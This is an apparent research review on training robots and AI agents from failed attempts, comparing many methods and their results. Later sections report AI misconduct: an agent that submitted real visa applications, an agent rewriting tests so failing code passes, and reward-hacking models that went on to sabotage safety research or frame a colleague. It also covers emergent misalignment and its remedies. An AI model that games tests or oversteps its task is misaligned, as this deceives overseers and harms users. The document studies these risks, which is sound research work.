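Training data for language models probably includes incident reports, because developers use large amounts of web text, and news stories and public databases are on the web. A model may learn from these reports that an AI agent once filed real visa applications by mistake, but that is different from training on the decisions that led to the mistake.

Behaviour cloning needs the instruction, what the agent observed at each step and what it did next. The public account of the visa incident supplies only an outline:

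| Needed for a trajectory | Available from the public account |
|---|---|
| The instruction | Fill in a practice form, but not the exact wording |
| Each observation | The practice form failed to load, but not what the agent saw |
| Each action | The agent found the real form and submitted it, but not the steps in between |
| The outcome | 20 incomplete applications, none of them processed |
| A better action | Not stated, though stopping to ask is an obvious candidate |

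Legally required reports may contain even less. Reports on California's form include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short statement and whether the event involved internal use. The Hugging Face attack involved more than 17,000 actions, which a short statement could only summarise.

A narrative is more useful for writing tests. A researcher could build a mock website on which the practice form fails to load and an imitation of the real form is easy to find, then run an agent a hundred times to see how often it submits the wrong one. The researcher doesn't need the original transcript, and no real government office receives a form. Hoefer similarly notes that incident records give evaluators actual behaviour to test for.

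However, the narrative in an incident report may omit the detail that caused the failure. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, whether the model stopped depended heavily on how recently it had been reminded to stay within the task. A one-page summary probably wouldn't record when that reminder appeared. A test built from the summary could therefore make the agent look much safer or much more dangerous than it was in the original situation.

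Anthropic has documented closing this gap for its own incidents, through those replays and by testing new monitoring tools on the cases it had disclosed. Both are uses in testing and monitoring rather than in training the agent. Both also depended on transcripts that only Anthropic and the investigators it admitted could read in full. A developer with only the public reports could build similar scenarios but could not replay the originals.

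Training on an incident would take further work. Someone would have to choose the step where the agent should have acted differently and write or generate a better continuation, because training on the unchanged transcript would teach the failure. The developer would also need to remove stolen credentials and private data, and keep some incidents out of training to test whether it had worked. Anthropic's archive has only four severe incidents, so a developer that trained on all of them would have none left for that test.

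## Teaching robots from failed attempts

Behaviour cloning trains a robot to copy its demonstrations, so adding failed attempts to them can teach it to fail. A robot that sees enough dropped bowls learns to drop bowls. The more successful methods use failures for other purposes, such as estimating whether a plan will work. Several of these methods have raised success rates, but few of the experiments show whether adding the same number of successful attempts would have worked as well.

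### The case for leaving failures out

Even a few bad recordings can make a trained robot much worse. Zhai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating What Works*, trained a robot arm on videos of people moving objects. Software tracked each object through the video, and the arm learned to move the object in the same way. Some of the resulting motions were wrong because the tracking had failed, and others were impossible for the arm. To find them, the researchers replayed every motion in a simulator with eight different grasps and discarded it if none worked.

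The filter removed only three to six of the 50 recordings for each task, with these effects on a real robot:

| Task | Successes without the filter | Successes with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 6 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Pouring | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Stirring | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Drawing | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

With a cruder tracking method, filtering also raised the number of successes at stirring from 8 to 18. The harm from bad data varied greatly between tasks. The bad data were faulty recordings of people who had succeeded, not failed robot attempts, so the study supports checking data more than discarding failures.

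*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* tests the effect of training on real failures, using a simple simulation of carrying an object to a goal. A policy trained on 150 good demonstrations succeeded 62.7% of the time. Another policy, trained on 150 demonstrations drawn from a set in which the gripper opened too early in 40% of them, succeeded 36.0% of the time. Both policies had the same amount of data, so the difference comes from the quality of the data.

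Milder defects, such as shaky movements, did less harm and were easier to filter out. According to the paper, this is because random wobbles tend to cancel out over many demonstrations, whereas a gripper that wrongly opens at the same stage of the task each time is a consistent error, so more demonstrations of it reinforce the mistake.

### Why a good detector can be a poor filter

To find the failures they want to leave out, many teams use curation metrics, which score each demonstration automatically so that the team can drop the lowest-scoring ones. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) compares seven of these metrics on a simulated task in which an arm puts a bowl on a plate.

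Of the 80 demonstrations, 64 were failures in which the gripper opened early and the arm kept moving with nothing in its grip. A policy trained on all 80 succeeded 3.3% of the time, while one trained on only the 16 good demonstrations succeeded 93.3% of the time. This result strongly supports filtering out failed demonstrations.

Bedi then ranked the demonstrations by each metric and trained a policy on each ranking's top 60. In the table, the detection score is the chance that a metric ranks a random good demonstration above a random failure, so guessing would score 50%.

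| What the metric favours | Detection score | Success of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Late opening of the gripper | 80% | 13.3% |
| Late opening and smooth movement combined | 76% | 91.1% |
| Similarity to the nearest good demonstrations | 71% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to the average good demonstration | 64% | 90.0% |
| Smooth movement | 45% | 63.3% |
| Typical movements, by an outlier test | 44% | 3.3% |
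| Little variation in the commands | 28% | 77.8% |

The gripper metric was the best detector but produced one of the worst policies. The paper calls that policy the worst, but in its results the outlier test's policy scored lower. Bedi attributes the poor policy to the metric ranking late drops above early ones. The metric therefore kept the failures that looked most like successes, while discarding some good demonstrations.

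That explanation is probably incomplete. With only 16 good demonstrations, any selection of 60 contains at least 44 failures, including the selections that led to success rates of 90%. There may be a tipping point, because this kind of policy roughly averages the commands demonstrated in similar situations, so removing a few failures could change its output from "open" to "stay closed". The results also varied widely between the three training runs for some metrics, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points in one case.

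The table is a poor guide to which metric to use. It covers only one task and one defect, and 80% of its demonstrations were bad, while Bedi puts the usual share at 20% to 40%. Some of the metrics also relied on a reference set of known good demonstrations, which a team may not have. The table does support Bedi's main recommendation to judge a filter by the policy it produces.

The study also found the episode-length problem that affects ArmnetBench. The failures ran longer, so four of the seven metrics perfectly separated good recordings from bad ones before Bedi cut them all to the same length.

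### Avoiding what failed

Researchers have looked for alternatives to copying for more than a decade. In *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, Grollman and Billard (2012) considered the case where the person demonstrating a task can't do it, so the robot sees only failures. Their methods steer the robot away from the failed attempts and use the variation between them to guide what it tries next. For example, if one throw lands short of a basket and another lands beyond it, a throw between the two is a sensible next try.

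The experiments indicated that failures contain information a robot can use to find a solution. When success was more common, however, the approaches compared did about equally well. The paper also concluded that the robot would most likely need further help from the user for more complex movements.

A rough calculation suggests why. If a movement has one adjustable quantity with ten possible settings, a few failures rule out many of them. With seven quantities, each with ten settings, there are ten million combinations, and a hundred failures rule out very few. A successful demonstration identifies a combination that works.

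### Choosing failures that resemble successes

Later methods combine failures with successes. In *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026) recorded 50 successful and 50 failed attempts to lift a cube with a teleoperated simulated arm. A standard imitation method succeeded 71.0% of the time after training on the successes alone and 71.6% after training on both successes and failures.

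Adding the failures did no measurable harm here, even though they made up half the data. This is plausibly because the operator failed in different ways, so no single wrong action dominated, whereas Bedi's failures all repeated the same mistake.

Miyamoto and colleagues' own method gives each demonstration a small set of adjustable numbers that change the network's attention, meaning which parts of the input it gives most weight to. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes the attention patterns for successes and failures apart. When the robot runs, it finds the successful demonstration whose opening image is most similar to the current scene and uses that demonstration's numbers. The failed demonstrations therefore affect the robot's behavior only through training.

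This method succeeded 74.2% of the time with successes alone and 77.8% with all the failures added. The researchers then measured how far each failure's attention pattern was from those of the successes, and retrained the network with only ten failures at a time:

| Failures added to the 50 successes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ten most like the successes | 79.4% |
| Ten from the middle of the ranking | 78.6% |
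| Ten at random | 75.8% |
| Ten least like the successes | 71.8% |

The top two rows are too close to rank, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is about three times its standard error. Since every row uses the same number of failures, the choice of failures seems to matter. The researchers suggest that an attempt that almost worked differs from a success in only a few details, which makes it easier to learn which details matter.

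Bedi's explanation is that the failures most like successes did the most harm. The two findings are compatible, because Bedi's policy copied every demonstration without labels, while Miyamoto and colleagues' network had labels showing which attempts had failed. Failures also made up at most a sixth of the network's data in this test, compared with nearly three-quarters or more in Bedi's.

### Telling the policy which attempts failed

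A simpler approach is to write the outcome into the instruction. During training, "success: True" or "success: False" follows each task description. When the policy runs, the label is always "success: True", which is meant to make the policy reproduce only the successful behaviour.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FailPatch*, tested this on four long simulated tasks, including stacking bowls and putting an object in a cabinet. They started with the vision-language-action model π0.5 and recorded 50 successful and 50 failed rollouts per task. The average success rates were:

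| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 49.5% |
| Further training on successful demonstrations | 52.75% |
| One outcome label for the whole attempt | 40.75% |
| A separate label for each part of the attempt | 46.0% |
| PPO | 55.75% |
| FailPatch | 60.5% |

Labelling each attempt by its outcome made the policy worse, partly because a single label marks even the sound early movements of a failed attempt as failure. Labelling each part of an attempt separately recovered some of the lost performance, but the policy still performed worse than the original.

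Park and colleagues got a similar result when they trained π0, a predecessor of π0.5, on both successful and failed attempts with a reward label. Its success rate fell from 47.7% to 30.0% on inserting plugs and from 67.5% to 50.8% on packing a drawer.

FailPatch, Yu and colleagues' own method, uses successful demonstrations to learn how to move and rollouts to learn when the policy needs correcting. It leaves the original policy unchanged and adds a small network that can adjust the policy's internal signals just before they become movements. Training works as follows:

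1. A language model looks at the images from each failed rollout and marks where it started to go wrong.
2. Up to that point, and throughout clean successes, training discourages any adjustment.
3. After that point, training pushes the signals towards those from the most similar moments of successful rollouts.
4. Successful demonstrations keep the adjusted movements close to ones that work.

The language model's marks were good enough for this purpose. Using people's marks instead raised the success rate by only half a percentage point, to 61.0%.

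PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also beat the original policy, but it needed 128 new attempts for each of its 100 updates, while FailPatch used a fixed set of 100 attempts per task. On three real tasks, with 30 trials each, FailPatch raised average success from 41.1% to 57.8%.

A version of FailPatch's network trained without rollouts reached only 49.25% in simulation, so the rollouts were clearly useful. But half of them were successes, and the third step needs both successes and failures, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the failures.

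### Planning with estimates of success

Failures can also help a robot choose between plans before it moves. In VINE, Park and colleagues' system, a planner describes the scene as objects and their relations. It proposes possible next steps, such as pushing a box aside, and predicts the scene that each would produce. Repeating this gives a tree of possible plans, and the planner picks the one with the highest estimated chance of success. A separate controller, trained only on successes, then carries out that plan.

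The estimates come from recorded attempts. During training, the target is 1 for a step that completes the task and 0 for a step that ends in failure. For any other step, the target is the estimate for the following scene, slightly reduced. A failure therefore lowers the estimates for the steps that led to it. If the data contained only successes, nothing would lower the estimate for a bad plan.

The researchers collected 450 attempts at inserting plugs into a power strip, of which 218 failed, and 240 attempts at packing an object into a cluttered drawer. Both tasks were simulated. The average success rates were:

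| System | Plug insertion | Drawer packing |
|---|---|---|
| π0 without a planner | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| VINE's planner, successes only | 50.0% | 66.3% |
| VINE's planner, successes and failures | 61.1% | 75.2% |

Trained without failures, the planner did slightly better than π0 alone on the plugs and slightly worse on the drawer. Adding failures raised success on both tasks, but the method for scoring plans also changed. The version trained only on successes had no learned estimates of success, so it ranked plans by the model's confidence in its own proposals. Some of the gain may come from the better scoring method, although that method needs failures to work well.

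Another test used GPT-4o as the planner, with and without examples of failure in its prompt. The examples raised its success rate on the drawer task from 59.1% to 68.3%, but lowered it on the plug task from 52.2% to 48.8%.

VINE also did better than π0 on a real robot, but Park and colleagues describe the data for that test as 100 expert demonstrations, so the result provides little evidence about learning from failures. Because the planner works only before the robot starts, it can't correct a slip halfway through a movement. The controller has also never trained on failures, and the researchers report that it struggles to correct itself after a disturbance.

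### Steering away from a model of failure

Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, use failures to influence the movements themselves. Many vision-language-action models produce a movement by starting with random numbers and refining them in several steps. The researchers gave π0.5 two action generators, one trained on successes and one on failures, which share the network that processes images and text. At every refinement step, the system subtracts part of the failure generator's prediction, f, from the success generator's prediction, s:

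guided prediction = s − λf, where λ = α(1 − cos(s, f))

The cosine is 1 when the two predictions point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The constant α sets the overall strength. When a robot first reaches for a cube, successful and failed attempts look much the same, so λ is close to zero and the failure generator has almost no effect. If the predictions diverge near the cube, λ grows and the failure generator steers the robot away from movements that failed before.

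Raising the strength, α, from 1 to 5 lowered the robot's success rate at stacking cubes from 84.7% to 76.0%.

The failures came from running a trained policy. The researchers also had a motion planner correct some of them, which produced extra successful trajectories, so they tested the guidance with and without these:

| Simulated task | Corrected trajectories | Without guidance | With guidance |
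|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a peg upright | No | 71.3% | 81.3% |
| Lifting a peg upright | Yes | 76.7% | 90.7% |
| Placing a bowl and a spoon | No | 38.6% | 50.7% |
| Placing a bowl and a spoon | Yes | 45.3% | 56.7% |

The two peg figures without guidance seem to be a mistake, because the paper's main results list them for stacking cubes. The main results for the peg without guidance are 70.7% and 80.0%, so the gains from guidance are still more than ten percentage points.

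The successful data are the same within each row, so this is fairly good evidence that the failures helped. But on an unfamiliar object, the corrected trajectories made a larger difference, raising success at lifting a new cylinder from 14.7% to 53.3%. The full method raised it to 62.7%.

On a real robot, guidance raised success at picking up a cube from 50% to 92%, with 50 trials per condition. But both conditions used the same network, with guidance switched on or off, and the test didn't include a policy trained only on successes. Training on failures may have made the network worse without guidance, in which case part of the gain only made up for that loss.

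### Learning a reward from both outcomes

In reinforcement learning, failures can help train a reward model, which scores the robot's behaviour as it practises. *RoboFailAtlas* does this with data from π0.5's attempts at 85 simulated tasks. Of its 124,354 trajectories, 85,969 are failures. Labels on 29,500 of the trajectories also record what went wrong, when, and whether the robot recovered.

The reward model looks at recent images and predicts the robot's progress, whether the task has succeeded and what kind of failure has occurred. The reward is then:

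reward = change in progress + predicted success at the end − penalties for failures

The penalties can distinguish attempts that would score the same on progress alone. Suppose a robot picks up a bottle, which raises its progress from 0 to 0.5, then drops it and picks it up again. The changes of +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 add up to 0.5, the same as for a robot that never dropped the bottle. A penalty for the drop makes the attempt without one score higher.

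The researchers used PPO to train π0.5 on five tasks with three different rewards, starting from a policy that succeeded 38.0% of the time:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The simulator's final verdict | 40.8% |
| Predicted progress and success | 40.0% |
| Predicted progress and success, with failure penalties | 50.6% |

The models in the last two rows trained on the same trajectories, including the failures, so the gain of 10.6 percentage points comes from the detailed labels and the penalties based on them. This suggests that a large archive of failures marked only "failed" may be of limited use for teaching robots.

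A language model drafted those labels, and people then reviewed them. The model's labels agreed with a human reference 82.2% of the time on a checked subset.

*RoboFailAtlas* also used failures to decide which successes to train on. The researchers identified the kinds of action that most often went wrong, such as pressing, and picked out matching segments from successful demonstrations, so the robot never imitated a failure in this test. Training on these segments gave an average success rate of 46.2%, compared with 39.6% for the same amount of data picked at random. But on one of the five tasks, the success rate was seven percentage points lower than with random selection.

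RECAP, the method Physical Intelligence used to train its model π*0.6, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and interventions in which an expert takes over. Miyamoto and colleagues describe it as using feedback on success and failure to estimate how well an attempt is likely to turn out from a given moment, and retraining the policy repeatedly. In principle, these estimates let a robot learn from the good part of a failed attempt. If the estimate rises while the robot picks up a shirt and falls when the robot drops it, training can encourage the first action and discourage the second. But because RECAP also uses expert interventions and successful attempts, an improvement over the starting policy wouldn't show what the failures contributed.

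### When failures help

Most of these experiments compare using failures with not using them, while something else changes too:

| Use of failures | Gain in percentage points | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attention patterns (Miyamoto and colleagues) | 3.6 | 50 more demonstrations |
| Corrections to a fixed policy (Yu and colleagues) | 11.3 | 50 successful rollouts per task |
| Estimates for a planner (Park and colleagues) | 8.9 to 11.1 | The way the planner scores plans |
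| Steering away from failures (Zheng and colleagues) | 10.0 to 14.0 | A second action generator and more trajectories overall |
| Failure penalties (*RoboFailAtlas*) | 10.6 | Nothing in the set of trajectories, which included failures in both cases |
| Choice of successes (*RoboFailAtlas*) | 6.6 | Nothing in the amount of training data |

None of them tests whether a team would gain more from a hundred failures or from a hundred extra successes. The answer may matter less than it seems, because failures are easier to collect. A policy produces failures whenever it runs, while a successful demonstration usually takes an operator's time. A failure could therefore be worth keeping even if it is much less useful than a success.

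The training method has the clearest effect. Yu and colleagues used the same rollouts in several ways, with results ranging from nine points below the original policy to eleven above it. In Park and colleagues' work, π0 got worse when it learned directly from failed attempts, but the result was better when only the planner used them.

Labels matter too, especially ones that mark when an attempt went wrong. Both *FailPatch* and *RoboFailAtlas* found that more detailed labels gave better results than a single label for the whole attempt. But detailed labels are not enough, since π0.5 still performed worse when Yu and colleagues put them in the instruction.

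It is less clear whether the failures have to come from the policy being trained. In theory, a policy's own failures should be more useful because they show the situations it will actually reach. Zheng and colleagues, Yu and colleagues and *RoboFailAtlas* all used a policy's own rollouts, with gains of around ten points. Yet VINE gained about as much from failures by human operators. When Park and colleagues instead retrained VINE with 600 rollouts from an existing policy, average success on four other tasks rose only from 38.9% to 40.6%. None of the studies compares the two sources on the same task. Miyamoto and colleagues' results suggest that the most useful failures are those that resemble successes.

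## Teaching software agents from failed runs

A failed software run is a series of separate messages and commands, unlike a failed robot attempt, which is a continuous movement. A developer can therefore leave one command out of training, or rewrite the opening request, without changing the rest of the run. Researchers have used this to recover training examples from runs that rejection sampling would discard.

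A weak model can also improve by copying failed software runs. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, training only on 5,000 failed coding runs raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks a model solved from 7.0% to about 28%. Training on 5,000 successful runs instead raised it to 30.9%. A stronger model had produced the runs, and much of what it did in the failed ones was sound.

### Leaving out the bad steps

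Step rejection fine-tuning tries to keep the sound parts of a failed run:

1. A strong model attempts many tasks, and tests sort the runs into successes and failures.
2. A critic, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, labels each step of a failed run as good, unnecessary or harmful. It does not know whether the run passed.
3. A smaller model trains on every step of the successes and on every step of the failures that the critic did not label harmful.

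The loss is the same as in behaviour cloning, except that each step has a weight w:

loss = −Σ w log π(action | everything before it)

The weight is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for every other step. As in *daVinci-Env*, a harmful step stays in the run's history, so the smaller model can still learn the correction.

The researchers took their runs from SWE-smith and evaluated each trained model seven times:

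| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 whole failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes, and 5,000 failures without their harmful steps | 32.2% |
| The same runs, without the harmful steps in either group | 29.4% |

Adding whole failed runs to the successful ones in the training data made the model worse. Adding the failed runs without their harmful steps improved it by 1.3 percentage points over training on successes alone (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). In the Open-SWE-Traces experiment described earlier, adding whole failed runs helped, perhaps because the team had already removed many of the worst ones.

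The gain is small, and adding failures may not be the best use of the effort. SWE-smith contains roughly 9,750 successes, so the team could have added almost 5,000 more successes instead, but it did not test this. The model solved 45.8% of tasks at least once in seven attempts, whether or not it was trained on the failures. The failures therefore seem to have made the model more consistent without extending the range of tasks it could solve.

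The critic was also unreliable. When the researchers labelled 20 runs by hand, they judged at most 24% of the steps in the unresolved runs to be mistakes. Across the 5,000 failures, the critic marked only 7.1% of steps. Compared with the hand labels, it caught 28% of the harmful steps, and about 40% of the steps it marked as harmful were not harmful. This may explain the last row of the table, since a critic that wrongly marks many steps as harmful will remove useful steps from successful runs.

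Keeping mistakes in an agent's history may hurt its performance during a task. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) measures how much of an agent's history consists of failed actions and their error messages, and finds that these errors are associated with lower success. Harder tasks could cause both, so this does not prove that the errors themselves lower success. The paper's remedy is to reward runs with fewer failed actions, which is a different aim from teaching an agent to recover from them.

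### Changing the goal

A run that fails at one task may be a good demonstration of another. This idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning method that Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017. If a simulated robot tries to push a block to point A but the block stops at point B, the method stores the attempt as a successful push to B.

For a robot, the new goal is just a different set of coordinates. For a language-model agent, somebody has to work out what the run achieved and write a plausible request for it. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, automates this in four stages:

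1. A detector classifies the failure and discards runs that crashed, produced nothing useful or contain serious errors, such as invented observations.
2. An extractor lists what the agent actually found or did.
3. One language model writes a new request that the run would satisfy, and a different model checks it against the full run. The writer gets up to three tries.
4. A program saves the run with its new request as training data.

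As a fallback, the pipeline also keeps some requests that only the first model considered good enough.

Ding tested the method on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, using 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model chosen because it was weak. The pipeline relabelled 2,144 of the failures, and the whole batch cost $2.98. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, solved 17.8% of 200 separate test tasks after training on the successes alone and 26.5% with the relabelled failures added. Three other models gained between 7.6 and 8.4 percentage points.

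The main danger is label noise, meaning new requests that the run does not really satisfy. Three annotators checked samples from different versions of the pipeline:

| Version | Accepted labels that were wrong | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence threshold | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| One model writes and scores the request | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| A second, different model checks it | 2.9% | 26.5% |

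On ToolBench, which tests agents on outside software services, 4.0% of the labels were wrong with both models. The 2.9% figure comes from only four wrong labels out of 137. Based on the sample counts, the second model appears to have discarded about 26 good labels to remove six bad ones, which is reasonable if failed runs are plentiful.

One of the paper's two worked examples appears to be wrong. An agent was asked to list which of a user's open issues on GitLab, a site for software projects, had not been updated in the last 30 days. It found 11 open issues, filtered them to the eight with recent updates, and reported eight open issues, none of them stale. The correct answer must have been the three it had filtered out. The pipeline gave the explanation that no issue met the condition and relabelled the run as a request to list all open issues. Both models accepted the new label, although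 the agent's final report still gave eight issues instead of 11. A model trained on this run may learn to give a confident wrong total.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from finding the right goal. When Ding paired the failed runs with random requests, the small model still solved 20.4% of the tasks, more than when it was trained on successes alone. Matching the request to the run clearly helped, but part of the improvement comes from something else, such as the extra practice with web pages.

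### One run under both methods

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent has to repair a program that crashes on customer names with accents. The crash affects both the CSV export, which produces a spreadsheet file, and the email export. The agent repairs only the CSV export, so the run fails and rejection sampling keeps none of it. An accurate critic and an accurate relabeller would treat the steps as follows:

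| Agent's step | Step rejection | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests and sees both exports fail | Train | Train |
| Finds and reads the CSV export code | Train | Train |
| Edits the import code by mistake | Keep in the history only | Train |
| Reruns the tests, which still fail | Train | Train |
| Undoes the edit and repairs the CSV export | Train | Train |
| Runs the CSV test, which passes | Train | Train |
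| Stops, with the email export still broken | Keep in the history only | Train |

Step rejection keeps the original request but doesn't train the model on the two mistakes. The bad edit stays in the history, so the model still learns to undo it. Relabelling keeps every step but changes the request to "Make the CSV export work for names with accents". Stopping after the CSV test is then correct, but the model also trains on the bad edit.

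In practice, the critic might well miss both mistakes. If it has an independent 28% chance of catching each one, it misses both about half the time and catches both only 8% of the time. Relabelling is easier to check here than on many websites, because the team could run the CSV test to confirm that the run met the new goal. But Ding tested relabelling only on web and tool-use tasks, so its benefit for coding agents is unknown.

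### Marked failures and preference pairs

A simpler option is to leave the run and its request unchanged and add a note that the attempt failed, like the outcome labels in the robot experiments. Ding put a one-sentence note before each of the 3,000 failed runs.

Another approach shows the model a successful and a failed run at the same task and trains it to prefer the success. It grew out of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for learning from people's choices between two answers. In 2024, Song and colleagues applied it to agents' successful and failed runs in a method called ETO. For each pair, the loss is:

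loss = −log σ(β × [change for the success − change for the failure])

The "change" is how much the logarithm of the run's probability has risen since training began. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds. The loss falls when the successful run gains probability relative to the failed one.

On the WebArena test tasks, Qwen2.5-7B had these results:

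| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original requests | 13.9% |
| The same failures, marked as failures | 14.5% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Success–failure pairs (ETO) | 21.0% |
| Relabelled failures and successes | 26.5% |

Across four models and both benchmarks, marking the failures raised scores by only 0.4 to 0.8 points compared with leaving them unmarked. As with the robots, one label for a whole run does not show which steps were wrong.

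Training on pairs of successful and failed runs worked better than training on successes alone for all four models, by 2.1 to 3.6 points. But like group-based reinforcement learning, it provides no training signal for tasks the agent always fails, and it penalizes the sound steps in failed runs.

Ding's full method also uses preference pairs, but builds them differently. Each pair contains the same run twice, with its new request in the preferred version and the original request, which the run failed to satisfy, in the other. Without these pairs, the small model's result fell from 26.5% to 24.0%.

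### Using failures to plan a second attempt

*FailForge* trains on no failed runs at all. It starts with the 832 programming tasks on which a strong model, Kimi K2.6, had failed five times, and uses the failures to help the model succeed:

1. An agent reads the failed runs, the test results and the correct repair from the project's history.
2. It writes a short guide to solving problems of that kind, which covers when the advice applies, the principles to follow, common mistakes and a suggested procedure.
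3. Another model rejects the guide if a reader could reconstruct the repair from it.
4. Kimi K2.6 tries the task up to five more times with the guide.
5. The researchers remove the guide from a successful run and train a smaller model on what remains.

Removing the guide matters because the smaller model will not have one after training. It has to learn to take the same steps from the task alone.

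The comparison with two simpler methods is informative, because each of them also had five extra attempts per task:

| Extra attempts | Tasks recovered | Smaller model's result on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.6% |
| Without help | 119 | 63.0% |
| With a hint about the specific bug | 352 | 63.8% |
| With a general guide | 218 | 66.2% |

Hints rescued the most tasks but produced a weaker model than the guides did. A model probably learns little about searching from runs that succeed because the agent already knows where to look. In a separate test, the researchers gave the strong model guidance written for a different task in the same project. The general guides kept 59% of their usefulness, compared with 21% for the hints.

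The guides' advantage over extra unaided attempts is less certain than it appears in the table. It shrank to 0.8 points with a larger student model, and on a test in several programming languages the two methods tied on the first attempt for both students. Each result also comes from a single first attempt at every task, and *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports that two evaluations of the same model on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 4.8 points, more than the 3.2 points between the guides and the unaided attempts.

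The method also needs a known solution. Without the correct repair, the result fell to 64.2%. Old bugs in public projects usually come with a known repair, but a developer will often have no reference solution for customers' tasks.

Failures can also guide the choice of training data. *CurateEvo* (2026) has a language model extract one to three specific weaknesses from a failed run, then uses them to decide which data to select, filter or rewrite. *ReflectRL* (2026) gives a model an expert's failed attempts at hard reasoning problems to reflect on. Later in training, the model has to reason without the failed attempts. Its performance improved across nine benchmarks.

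### Failures of skill and failures of conduct

The accented names example is a failure of skill, because the agent tried to do what the user wanted and got part of it wrong. In a failure of conduct, the agent does something it should not do, whether or not this achieves the intended result. For example, the agent might fail to repair the email export and then rewrite the email test so that it always passes.

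Some failures are hard to classify as mistakes or deliberate violations. An airline agent that skips a required look-up may not have understood the rule, or may have ignored it. The distinction still matters for training, because a model that copies a clumsy edit becomes a slightly worse programmer, while one that copies an agent rewriting a test to make failing code pass may learn that cheating is acceptable.

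None of the methods above reliably removes the rewritten test:

- In step rejection, the critic should label the rewrite harmful, but it misses most harmful steps.
- In relabelling, the new request concerns only the CSV export. The rewrite does not stop the run from satisfying it, so the run could pass as a perfect demonstration.
- In a second attempt with a guide, the old run never enters the training data, but the agent could cheat again in the new one.

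The experiments with these methods measured how many tasks the trained models completed. The results are evidence about skill, but they do not show whether the models also became more willing to break rules.

### When misconduct spreads

The objection to training on recorded misconduct is that the model may learn more than the recorded act. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that made this concern prominent. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

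The broad misconduct did not appear in the original tests when users in the training data asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, as well as the code itself.

Reward hacking, in which a model cheats to pass an automatic check, can spread in the same way. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) with Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model. They gave it 103 programming problems with wrong tests, described some ways to cheat and rewarded it for passing. By the end of training, the model cheated almost every time. It also behaved worse in unrelated evaluations, including one in which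 it could frame a colleague for a crime. Models trained with cheat-proof tests did not change in this way.

This is strong evidence against rewarding or imitating recorded cheats, but it has little bearing on other uses of the same records. A developer who trains a detector on cheating runs, or uses them as the rejected examples in preference pairs, is not teaching the agent to reproduce them. Some models have also learned to cheat in training without developing much broader misconduct.

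### Remedies and their limits

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission is less likely to become dishonest in general. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with such a prompt still learned to cheat, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. The remedy may not work everywhere, since Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit.

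Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this belief in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model's answers then favoured reward hacking, even when challenged. Despite this, the model still generalised badly after it learned to cheat. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models trained without the documents.

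Other remedies can hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave bad answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when they asked for the answers in a format that resembled code.

Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked better, but the rate in the code-like format was still 0.41%, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions. Inoculation prompts can also become triggers. In one test, GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately wrong answers it had written under such a prompt, and later gave bad answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions when the same prompt was present.

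An archive of agent runs also mixes good and bad behaviour, so this result suggests that a few cheating runs could do harm even among thousands of honest ones. A developer who trains on such an archive should test the agent in settings that resemble the bad runs, because the problem might not appear in ordinary conversation.

In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. This teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour. The method reduced several kinds of gaming, including writing code that handles only the cases in a faulty test.

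Removing the cheating runs may not be enough. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers had a model write answers under a prompt that encouraged cheating. They then trained the model on only the honest answers, with the prompt removed, and it became more likely to cheat. It may have learned this from the reasoning that accompanied the answers. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, and in 32% the model stated an intention to pass the tests. A filter that checks only the final code would miss such reasoning.

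*FailForge* also removes a prompt before training, and in that case the smaller model learned a useful way of working. A model can evidently learn whatever a hidden prompt adds to the runs it trains on, good or bad. A team that reuses old runs therefore needs to know what instructions the agent had when it produced them.

### Cheats that agents read

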